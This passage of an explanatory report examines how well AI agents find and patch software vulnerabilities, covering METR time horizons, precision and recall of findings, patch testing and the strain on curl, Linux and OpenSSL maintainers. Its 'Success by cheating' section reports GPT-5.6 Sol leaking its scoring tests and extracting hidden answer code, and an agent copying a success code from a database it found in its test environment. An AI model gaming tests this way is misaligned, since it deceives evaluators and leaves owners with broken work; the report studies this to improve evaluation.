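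Zhao thinks this reasoning confuses how risk changes during a task with how tasks differ from one another. Suppose half of the tasks are familiar, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is constant within every task. Across all tasks, however, the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 15 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, or 0.21 times as long. The agent fails many unfamiliar tasks even when they are short, and most of the long tasks it completes are familiar. Someone who looked only at the combined curve would conclude that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

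Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In Zhao's version of the model, if the failure rate is constant within each task, requiring four successes in a row makes the horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it became only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which would mean the failure rate rises during a task. But this conclusion depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. When Zhao used only the tasks in METR's newer data that people had timed, he could no longer rule out a constant rate for any leading model.

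How best to divide up work depends on whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If it rises, it makes sense to split a long audit into short runs that each start afresh, as most systems that search code already do. If it falls, the start of each run is the riskiest part, so splitting the audit could cause more failures. For now, a team would learn more from trying both short and long runs on its own code than from the current evidence.

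The models disagree most seriously at high success rates. For Opus 4.5, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull does, yet Ord notes that its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. He thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability, but he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

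### Tasks longer than 16 hours

Later models did so well that METR began to run out of tasks they failed. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

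In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for the same model. The constant-rate model would predict at least 5 hours, so the gap looks much smaller than it was for Opus 4.5, but it could be larger than it looks because 16 hours is only a lower limit. The figures also come from different sets of tasks, since METR (2026) had replaced its original set in January and re-estimated the horizons of older models.

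On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can score may therefore be weak evidence of how well models do work that an expert must judge.

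### Success by cheating

An agent can also appear to succeed without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

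| How METR treats a cheating run | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if the run had never happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

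The lowest figure is probably the most useful to someone handing over work, because a program that passes its tests by cheating is still broken. Cheating is also worse than an ordinary failure, which at least shows the owner that the work isn't done. The empty stand-ins in the Bun translation were a milder example.

Wiz Research and Irregular came across something similar. After one of their agents ran out of ways to attack a website, it explored its own test environment, found a database that the researchers had left open by mistake, and copied the secret code meant to prove that an attack had succeeded. The companies closed the opening once they saw what had happened. Because the code was genuine, checking the answer alone would not have caught the cheating. Somebody has to examine how the agent got the answer.

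### Agents with less direction

When Wiz Research and Irregular gave the agents one website at a time, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success, counting failed attempts, and the other three cost $1 to $10. The companies then asked agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted all the websites. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested surface-level problems, whereas a human tester narrowed her focus when something looked promising.

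An agent did worse in a real investigation, in which Wiz wanted to find out how an intruder had got into a customer's server. Wiz gave the agent three folders that an initial scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all variations on sophisticated attacks against those folders, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a broader scan with 350,000 possible addresses, found a management page and logged in with the default username and password, both "guest". This took about five minutes, but the investigator had already watched the agent fail and so knew where not to look.

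Both tests used models from 2025, and the companies say later ones are more capable. But repeated attempts are still less useful when an agent relies too heavily on its instructions. If the owner of the image library tells the agent in all 60 runs that the flaw must be in the header reader, every run may search there.

Naam's more recent figures suggest that ordinary work is still much harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and an expert who knows the code may finish in minutes what takes METR's testers hours. METR's researchers had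 estimated that such experts could be up to ten times faster, which would still leave the projections three or four times longer than Naam's estimates.

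## Checking an agent's security audit

The owner of the image library can't act on her six entries until she knows which of the flaws are real. She also needs some idea of what the agent missed and, if it wrote patches, whether they work. Answering one of these questions doesn't help much with the others, because an agent could report a real flaw, miss fifty more and write a patch that doesn't fix the one it found.

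### Why accurate detectors raise false alarms

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the code's flaws that the agent reported. Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is how common flaws are in the code.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 20 of them are vulnerable. A detector catches 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980. It reports 16 real flaws and about 100 false ones, so only about 14% of its reports are true. The false reports outnumber the real ones because the program has far more safe functions than vulnerable ones.

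A second check can improve the list a lot. The table shows what happens if the check keeps 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | True reports | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 16 | About 100 | 14% | 80% |
| After the second check | About 14 | About 5 | 74% | 72% |

Someone has to read only about 19 reports after the second check, instead of 116, but the check also discards one or two real flaws. Without a second check, a detector that catches 80% of the flaws could reach even 90% precision only if it flagged no more than about one in 5,600 of the functions that have no flaw.

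The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the detector. If both tend to misread code in the same way, the check might keep half of the false reports, and precision would rise only to 22%.

The same detector can also be much more precise on worse code. In a neglected program with 200 vulnerable functions out of 10,000, it would reach 62% precision without a second check. Measuring an agent's precision on old printer software therefore doesn't show how precise it will be on a heavily audited browser. Discarding code that outsiders can't reach, as OpenAnt does, also raises the base rate, provided the filter doesn't discard the flaws too.

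### Ranking the checkers

The owner has four main ways to check a report, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Checker | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second model's opinion | Another reader finds the flaw plausible | Whether both models misread the code in the same way |
| A reproducible crash | The program fails on this input | Whether an attacker could supply the input or gain anything |
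| A working proof of vulnerability | An attacker gains something in the test setup | Whether real users run the software that way |
| The maintainer's judgement | The behaviour breaks a promise the software makes | Whether the maintainer had the time and knowledge to judge |

A second model's opinion is easy to get, but a model that only reads code can accept a false finding or reject a real one. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software that reads MATLAB data files. The code works out a count from the file, reserves eight bytes of memory per item and then writes that many items. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6 with access to the full source code, rejected the flaw. It wrongly concluded that any overflow would affect the amount of memory and the number of writes equally, because both depended on the same count.

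It had overlooked the multiplication by eight. A count of 2⁶¹ fits in a 64-bit number, but eight times 2⁶¹ is 2⁶⁴, which wraps round to zero. The program would then reserve no memory and start writing. Zheng and colleagues' system, Veritas, traced the count through the compiled program and then ran the program. A memory checker recorded a write just past the end of a block of zero bytes, and the program crashed.

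Running the software removes most doubts of this kind. Veritas, which looks only for reads and writes outside the proper memory, produced no false positives among 623 candidates that the researchers validated exhaustively, and two in sampled audits. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that, in a security drive on the company's own systems, agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After that test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, although OpenAI doesn't say who judged whether a finding was false.

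The other 80.5% of findings weren't necessarily wrong. OpenAI had to work through missing dependencies and configuration differences before it could tell whether a flaw didn't reproduce or the test hadn't run properly. An owner who discards every finding without a crash gains precision but may lose a lot of recall.

Even a reproducible crash proves only that the program has a bug. The bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to harm someone else. If a picture crashes an image library inside a desktop viewer, the person who opened the picture just has to reopen the viewer. If someone uploads the same picture to a website that uses the library to make thumbnails, it could take the site down for everyone.

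An agent can also cause a crash that no outsider could. For example, it might write a small program that passes a negative width directly to one of the library's internal functions, even though every public route into the library rejects negative widths. Granberry and colleagues tested for this in their search of web applications and reproduced only 920 of their 1,050 bugs through the application as a whole.

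Some serious flaws never cause a crash. The Rocket.Chat login that accepted any password ran smoothly, so a tool that checked only for crashes would have missed it. A proof of vulnerability for that flaw has to show what the attacker gains, such as a successful login with the wrong password.

In its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could use it to forge certificates and make a fake banking site look legitimate. Such a demonstration is persuasive, but it may not reflect how people use the software. An agent that builds both the attack and the test environment might switch on an option that no sensible user would, or leave out a protection that real installations have.

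Maintainers are usually the best judges of whether a reported bug is a real security problem. A maintainer may know that a function reads only files the program itself has written, or that the manual warns users not to expose a feature to the internet. She can still be wrong, especially about a subtle memory error that she looks at after a day's work. A file that crashes the program is better evidence than her opinion about whether the error occurs, so the most convincing findings have both a working proof and the maintainer's agreement.

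### Published precision figures

Lbath and colleagues rate agents by precision because people can check every result an agent delivers, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed in real software. They also treat precision as a rough guide to how much human review the results still need. The precision figures they collected vary widely.

| Reports | Share judged real | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
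| Mythos Preview's findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% of 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| XBOW's submissions to bug-bounty programmes | 72% of 886 closed reports | The programmes that received them |
| Reports to wolfSSL | 97% | wolfSSL, by its own account |
| Reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, in 2025 | About 5% | curl's maintainers |

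The curl figure covers all the reports the project received, whoever or whatever produced them, and many people sent its maintainers AI output that turned out to be invalid. A low rate like this reflects how carelessly people use the tools as much as how good the tools are, so the gap between wolfSSL and curl doesn't mean that agents work on one project and fail on the other.

According to Lbath and colleagues, XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's reports before submitting them, so the agent's own precision was probably lower than 72%. The company had submitted 1,060 reports by then, and the 72% excludes those that were still open. In 2026, a security firm independently assessed a commercial agent called Aikido Attack and confirmed 96% of its findings.

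The Mythos Preview figure has the largest sample and mostly outside reviewers. The model rated all 1,752 findings as high or critical. Reviewers judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62.4%), so 493 were real but less serious. The model is therefore more reliable for deciding whether a flaw exists than for deciding whether it needs urgent repair.

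These rates apply only to the kind of finding the firms reviewed. Anthropic (2026) defines its "candidates" as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage, so multiplying its November total of 37,966 candidates by 90.6% would not give a meaningful number of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also warns that its true positives include flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, for instance because the affected code isn't normally reachable. The security firms confirm the findings before the maintainers assess them, and the firms can make mistakes. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

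The maintainers' verdicts have been less favourable so far. About five months after the project began, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which led Garrity to question Anthropic's true-positive rate, which was 91.4% by then.

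The ledger doesn't settle how often the findings are false. If every withdrawn finding was false, false findings made up about 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, roughly what Anthropic's rate would predict. But of the 449 findings that had been fixed, withdrawn or marked as duplicates, 55% were withdrawn. The second figure probably overstates the share that are false, because a maintainer can dismiss a bad report in minutes, while a good one may need weeks of work. The outcomes of the 2,096 reports that maintainers had received but not yet fixed will show which figure is closer to the true rate.

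Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among the findings with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, which turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, but the severity comparison covers many projects, and the security firms had also lowered many of the model's ratings. The owner of the image library should expect to re-rank an agent's findings by severity herself.

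The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but it means outsiders can't yet repeat most of the assessments. Not all developers claim their models are this precise. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that frontier models still produce many false positives. In that programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce the evidence, compare each finding with the project's documentation and remove duplicates before a maintainer sees anything. The precision of the findings a maintainer receives can therefore be far higher than that of the model's original output.

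### What a clean report leaves out

An agent could reach 100% precision by reporting one obvious flaw and stopping. If it reports nothing, the code may have no flaws, or the agent may have looked in the wrong places.

A clean report should be more reassuring when the agent has higher recall, meaning that it finds a larger share of the real flaws. An owner who thinks there is a 50% chance that her library contains a serious flaw should lower her estimate to about 17% after a clean report if the agent would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the agent would find it only 30% of the time, she should lower her estimate only to about 41%.

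She can at least ask which files the agent read and which tests it ran. A clean report is worth very little if a filter dropped half the library or the test programs never compiled. Even a thorough search can miss bugs, as past human audits and fuzzing have. In the software whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, the monthly number of reported severe bugs that were at least ten years old rose to between 6 and 11 times its 2025 level in the four months from July 2026. Earlier reviewers of the Linux kernel, Windows and other software had evidently missed them.

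The owner can have two agents search the same code separately, then use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of flaws. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say one agent finds 40 real flaws and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second agent found half of the first agent's flaws. If it finds half of all flaws, its 30 must be half of the total, so the library has about 60:

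estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the agents found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so they missed about 10 of the estimated 60. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 15 flaws in common instead of 20, the total would be 80.

Somebody has to remove the false reports before doing the calculation. Two agents are less likely to invent the same flaw than to find the same real one, so false reports tend to increase each agent's total more than the overlap. If 10 of the first agent's 40 findings were false, and none of those were among the 20 that both agents reported, the corrected estimate would be 45.

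### Blind spots that agents share

The calculation also assumes that a flaw found by one agent is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second. In practice, both agents may tend to find and miss the same kinds of flaws. If the library had another 40 flaws that appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment, and neither agent could detect them, the agents would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100.

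Even partial blind spots can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard, and two agents each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each agent finds 45 flaws, and they have about 32 or 33 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 62. Together the agents have found 57 or 58 different flaws, so the owner would conclude that only about five remain, when there are more than 40.

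Language models seem to share mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark test of an old engineering idea, building several independent versions of a program so that one version's mistake doesn't affect the others. Three versions written by language models gave only 43% of the benefit expected from truly independent versions. The test was about writing code, but models that make the same mistakes when they write code may well overlook the same mistakes when they read it.

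Differences between the searches can also shift the estimate in the opposite direction. The symbolic search by Granberry and colleagues found 1,050 bugs, and direct inspection by the same model found 1,824, with 738 found by both. From these numbers, the formula gives a total of about 2,600 bugs, of which the two searches together found 2,136.

That figure is unreliable. Symbolic execution mostly found crashes on unusual inputs, while inspection mostly found wrong outputs, which reduces the overlap and pushes the estimate up. The shared model and the researchers' loose matching of bugs between the two searches push it down. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

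When two similar agents search in similar ways, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Using a different model or method for the second search would make it more trustworthy. If the estimate is high, the owner should keep looking, but a low estimate shouldn't reassure her much.

### Planted flaws and formal proof

The owner could also plant flaws, much as literature reviewers can mix in papers they know are relevant. If she plants 20 in a copy of the library and the agent finds 15, its measured recall is 75%. With so few flaws, though, its true recall could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

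Realistic flaws are difficult to plant. People who plant them are likely to choose familiar mistakes, such as a missing size check, while flaws that have survived years of auditing are probably less familiar. Flaws from public collections are more natural, but a model may have seen them in training. Korda and Evron cite research in which models passed leaked software tasks up to 4.9 times as often as unseen ones. They also note that one standard collection of more than 80,000 test cases puts the type of flaw in the file names, so a model could get the answer without reading the code. In several other collections, between 20% and 71% of the labels were wrong.

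A good score may also apply to only one kind of flaw. Veritas found 90% of the flaws in a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities, but every flaw in it involved reading or writing outside the proper memory. The result doesn't show how many faulty password checks Veritas would find. OpenAnt focuses instead on data from outside that reaches a dangerous operation, and Korda and Evron argue that recall on general collections of flaws would be an unfair test of it. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but a program's owner still has to worry about flaws outside a tool's scope, so she needs to know what that scope is.

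A formal proof is a computer-checkable mathematical argument that a program has some property for every permitted input, so it involves no sampling. If somebody proved that the image decoder never writes outside its memory, the owner could stop looking for flaws of that kind.

Writing such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which language models were used to produce proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash. These proofs cover only bounded inputs. A proof limited to small pictures would not cover the enormous width that triggers the faulty multiplication in the image library. A proof that a program never crashes wouldn't have ruled out the Rocket.Chat flaw either.

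Somebody also has to state correctly what the program should do. Granberry and colleagues describe how a rule that is too loose can leave a bug undetected. For the function that subtracts a discount from a subtotal, a rule requiring only that the result be a number would let a negative balance through. Most types of badly written rule in their system can be spotted by the false alarms they cause, but this type causes none.

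Their searches were also rarely complete. CrossHair, the symbolic tool, exhaustively explored 3.6% of the functions, and Granberry and colleagues call even these results strong evidence, not proof. Lbath and colleagues note that failures in fully verified systems have mostly occurred at their unverified interfaces with other software. A proof is therefore most useful for a small, dangerous part of a program, such as the code that calculates how much memory an image needs.

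### Whether the patch works

The owner's existing tests can't show that a security patch works, because she wrote them before she knew about the flaw. They check that ordinary images still open. Adding the crashing file as a test covers only one route to the faulty multiplication, so an agent could pass every test by blocking that route and leaving others open.

People also write incomplete security fixes. In 2020, PyYAML, a library that many Python programs use to read configuration files, needed a second CVE record because the fix for an earlier vulnerability was incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study from before language models in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

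Agents have often done worse than that in tests. Engenious' *AI generated patches fail half the time* describes an experiment by 1Password, a maker of password managers. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,080 patches for six known vulnerabilities in open-source software. Only 26% of the patches fully and cleanly resolved the vulnerability, and 53.9% failed, broke something, or both. There were about a thousand attempts at each vulnerability, but only six vulnerabilities, so a different six could have given quite different results.

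A smaller benchmark, described in *Show HN* by its developer, ggattip, used 20 vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects. ggattip gave five agents three versions of the instructions and scored their patches with hidden security tests from the maintainers' fixes. The best success rate was 50%. Some failed patches were coherent and passed all the ordinary tests but left the vulnerability in place.

Hidden tests can also reject valid patches, because a test based on one good patch may require details that other good patches don't share. Five of CVE-Bench's security tests had rejected valid patches that solved the problem differently, according to a correction dated 28 May 2026 to its *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. Correcting the tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

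The library's owner could get better evidence by having a new agent attack the patched version without showing it the reasoning behind the patch. The attack might reveal that the flaw can still be exploited. She could also open several thousand ordinary images with the old and new versions and compare the results pixel by pixel to look for anything the patch broke. She would still have to read the patch to judge whether it corrects the multiplication or only blocks the known ways of reaching it.

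A model could do some of this reading. Lbath and colleagues report that a model judge agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time on a benchmark of fixes for real vulnerabilities. But we can't tell from that rate alone how many bad patches the judge would let through.

The owner would need separate error rates for good and bad patches, because a judge that agrees with human readers 85% of the time could be making very different mistakes. Suppose 50 out of 100 patches are good and the judge disagrees with the readers about 15. If it accepted 15 bad patches, 23% of the 65 it accepted would be bad. If it rejected 15 good ones, all 35 that it accepted would be good. If 85 of the 100 patches were good, a judge that accepted everything would also reach 85% agreement. The error rates should preferably come from software in use, since the 85% comes from a benchmark.

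The most impressive figure from real software comes from the Defense Factory, OpenAI's system for finding and fixing flaws in its own products. OpenAI reports that agents wrote all the patches and that engineers later undid 0.53% of them. People still review important changes before the company deploys them. Lbath and colleagues rely on the 0.53% figure to date expert-level patching by unattended agents to September 2026.

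That seems generous, because engineers roll back a change when they notice that it has caused trouble. Somebody will notice within minutes if a patch stops customers from logging in. But a patch that only partly fixes the vulnerability causes no visible trouble, so nobody has a reason to undo it until an attacker or another audit finds the gap. The rollback rate is therefore decent evidence that the patches rarely broke anything obvious, and much weaker evidence that they removed the flaws. OpenAI also measured its own system, and it doesn't say how many fixes there were or how long it watched them.

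OpenAI cautions that accepting a patch or closing a ticket doesn't prove that a flaw is gone. Its follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had merged hadn't reached the company's running systems. After a small trial, it expanded its checks on deployed fixes. The owner of the image library can do something similar by downloading her new release as a user would and testing it with the images that caused crashes, along with some variations the agent has never seen.

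## The work left to software maintainers

Even a correct report makes work for the maintainer. If a stranger's agent had sent the owner of the image library the same six entries unrequested, she would still have had to test each one, fix the real flaws and warn her users.

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, have described this work in unusual detail. No company owns curl, and a small team maintains it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full-time since 2019. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and most other internet-connected devices.

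### From invented reports to accurate ones

In 2025, many of the reports that curl received described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg examines one in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). It described a flaw in a function that was not in curl and a crash that never happened, and it included made-up debugger output. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025* mentions two reports whose test code didn't use curl. But several accurate and detailed reports arrived that same week, so the team couldn't dismiss all the reports.

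It takes a minute to ask a model for a flaw in curl and paste its invented answer into a form, but a curl maintainer then has to search the code, build the program and try the supposed attack. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg complained that checking such reports was exhausting the team, and that people were also sending more careless reports they had written themselves. Because curl paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities, a careless sender might make money and risked very little.

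At the end of January 2026, the curl project stopped paying for security reports. It also left HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, and asked people to use GitHub instead. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls that move a mistake. By 1 March, curl was back on HackerOne but still paid no rewards.

The invented reports had nearly disappeared by spring. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some senders, but the models were also improving, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Infosecurity Magazine that genuine findings began arriving in large numbers that spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to stronger models for security work.

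By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. The June release included 18 published vulnerabilities, a record at the time according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. The October release fixed 22, which *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) had announced a week earlier. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with a total of 188 over curl's entire history as of May.

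### Hours to days for each report

Somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge how much it matters, write a fix, work out which version introduced the flaw, write an advisory for users, and discuss this with the finder and the rest of the security team. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

Better reports take maintainers longer to review. A maintainer can close a report about a nonexistent function after searching the code for it. But if a report correctly shows that curl misbehaves when a program combines four unusual settings, she has to work out whether any real program would do that, and whether an attacker would gain anything if it did.

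Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which periodically scans the code of open-source projects that sign up, gave the curl team a lot of this work at once. Curl joined at the end of October 2026. On 5 November, an automatic email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding had its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch.

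Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of the 45:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug at all | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last finding would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems in the code, but only 11% of the 45 described vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with an average of about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and then write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, 11 of the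 bugs were still open. No user had ever complained about problems like these, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial.

The load on OpenSSL, the encryption library, has grown even faster. Its team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that reports and enquiries had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. If each one takes four hours, the monthly work has grown from 36 hours, less than a week of one person's time, to 280 hours, or one and three-quarter full-time jobs. Four hours is only an assumption, and some enquiries probably take five minutes. But to handle 70 in the original 36 hours, the team could spend an average of no more than about 31 minutes on each.

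A team that can't quite keep pace with incoming reports falls further behind each month. If 70 reports arrive each month and the team can deal with 50, 240 are waiting after a year, and nobody knows which of those are serious. Stenberg says that a backlog outside one's control takes a mental toll. In May he was spending nearly all his days on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

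Scanning code can now be much cheaper than reading the results. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer who spent half an hour on each finding would need 1,780 hours to read them all, which the company prices at $128,000. Reading only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high would still cost about $36,000 at the same wage, more than 100 times the price of the scan.

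### Different people, the same flaw

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote that the flood of AI reports had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", as TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports. He complained mostly about duplicates, which arrive because different people run the same tools on the same code and find the same flaws. The developers on the list then spend their time forwarding messages to the right person or explaining that the bug was fixed a month ago. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

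Private reporting makes duplicate reports more common, because a researcher can't see that others have already reported the flaw. Torvalds argues that a bug anyone can find with a common tool is hardly a secret. Lbath and colleagues note that Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat bugs found with a language model as public. Finders can then check for an existing report before writing another, but attackers can also read about some flaws before anyone has fixed them.

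More people are also looking for vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. About 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one, up from 51% in 2025. A first-time finder is less likely to know what a particular project counts as a vulnerability, and the maintainers may have to explain it to each of them.

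Many projects besides curl, Linux and OpenSSL are struggling with the same overload. Stenberg's slides name 28 overloaded projects, including Firefox, Django, Python, Ruby and Wireshark.

### Do more findings make software safer?

Stenberg still welcomes the reports. He points out that the bugs were already in the code and that curl gets better each time the team fixes one. But more findings make people safer only if the reports are true, somebody fixes the flaws, the fixes reach a release, and users install it.

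**False reports are no longer the main obstacle.** Most reports to curl now describe a real bug, though few describe one an attacker could use. The occasional serious report matters a great deal. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with OSS Scanner in curl's uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that runs several transfers over one connection. If a malicious server broke off an upload in a particular way, curl would later use memory it had already released. By then the server could have filled that memory with its own data, and in the worst case it could make the victim's computer run the attacker's code.

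Stenberg thinks an attack would succeed only in rare circumstances and would usually just crash the program. Still, the flaw was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high. The maintainers had to read the report to learn how serious the flaw was. For that reason, Stenberg rejects the advice, common among people who object to AI, to ignore anything a model helped write.

Whether anyone fixes a flaw depends on who receives the report. Lbath and colleagues found that organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, grew 1.6-fold. Vendors and projects therefore probably did much of the extra searching themselves. Few records name the tool used, so nobody can tell how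 much of the rise is due to language models.

The time to fix a flaw has changed little. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median for reports from outsiders was 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix a flaw when the report named an AI system.

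The Zero Day Initiative figure covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so a report that has sat unread since March doesn't raise the median. Vendors have still coped remarkably well if they are fixing more than twice as many flaws in the same time. But many of these vendors have paid security staff, so the sample is weak evidence about volunteers. The initiative also gives vendors 120 days, so a median of around 100 may partly reflect how long they are allowed to take. From January 2028, Project Zero plans to publish flaws after 30 days, and these vendors would then have to work more than three times as fast to have a fix ready.

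Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports each programme had got fixed:

| Programme | How the reports reach the code's owner | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | A small, selected set | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | A small, selected set | 87 | 82 | 94% |
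| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap between the 5% and 94% fix rates to careful selection, because the programmes also differ in the software they search, the share of their reports that are valid, the severity of the flaws and the age of the reports. Age alone can produce a large gap. If maintainers fix every report exactly two months after receiving it, a programme that sent 800 of its 1,000 reports in the past month will have had no more than 20% of them fixed so far. Google's Big Sleep sent very few reports, while Anthropic sent thousands in a short time. The reports Anthropic sent directly may also include more false or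 trivial ones, since no outside firm had checked them.

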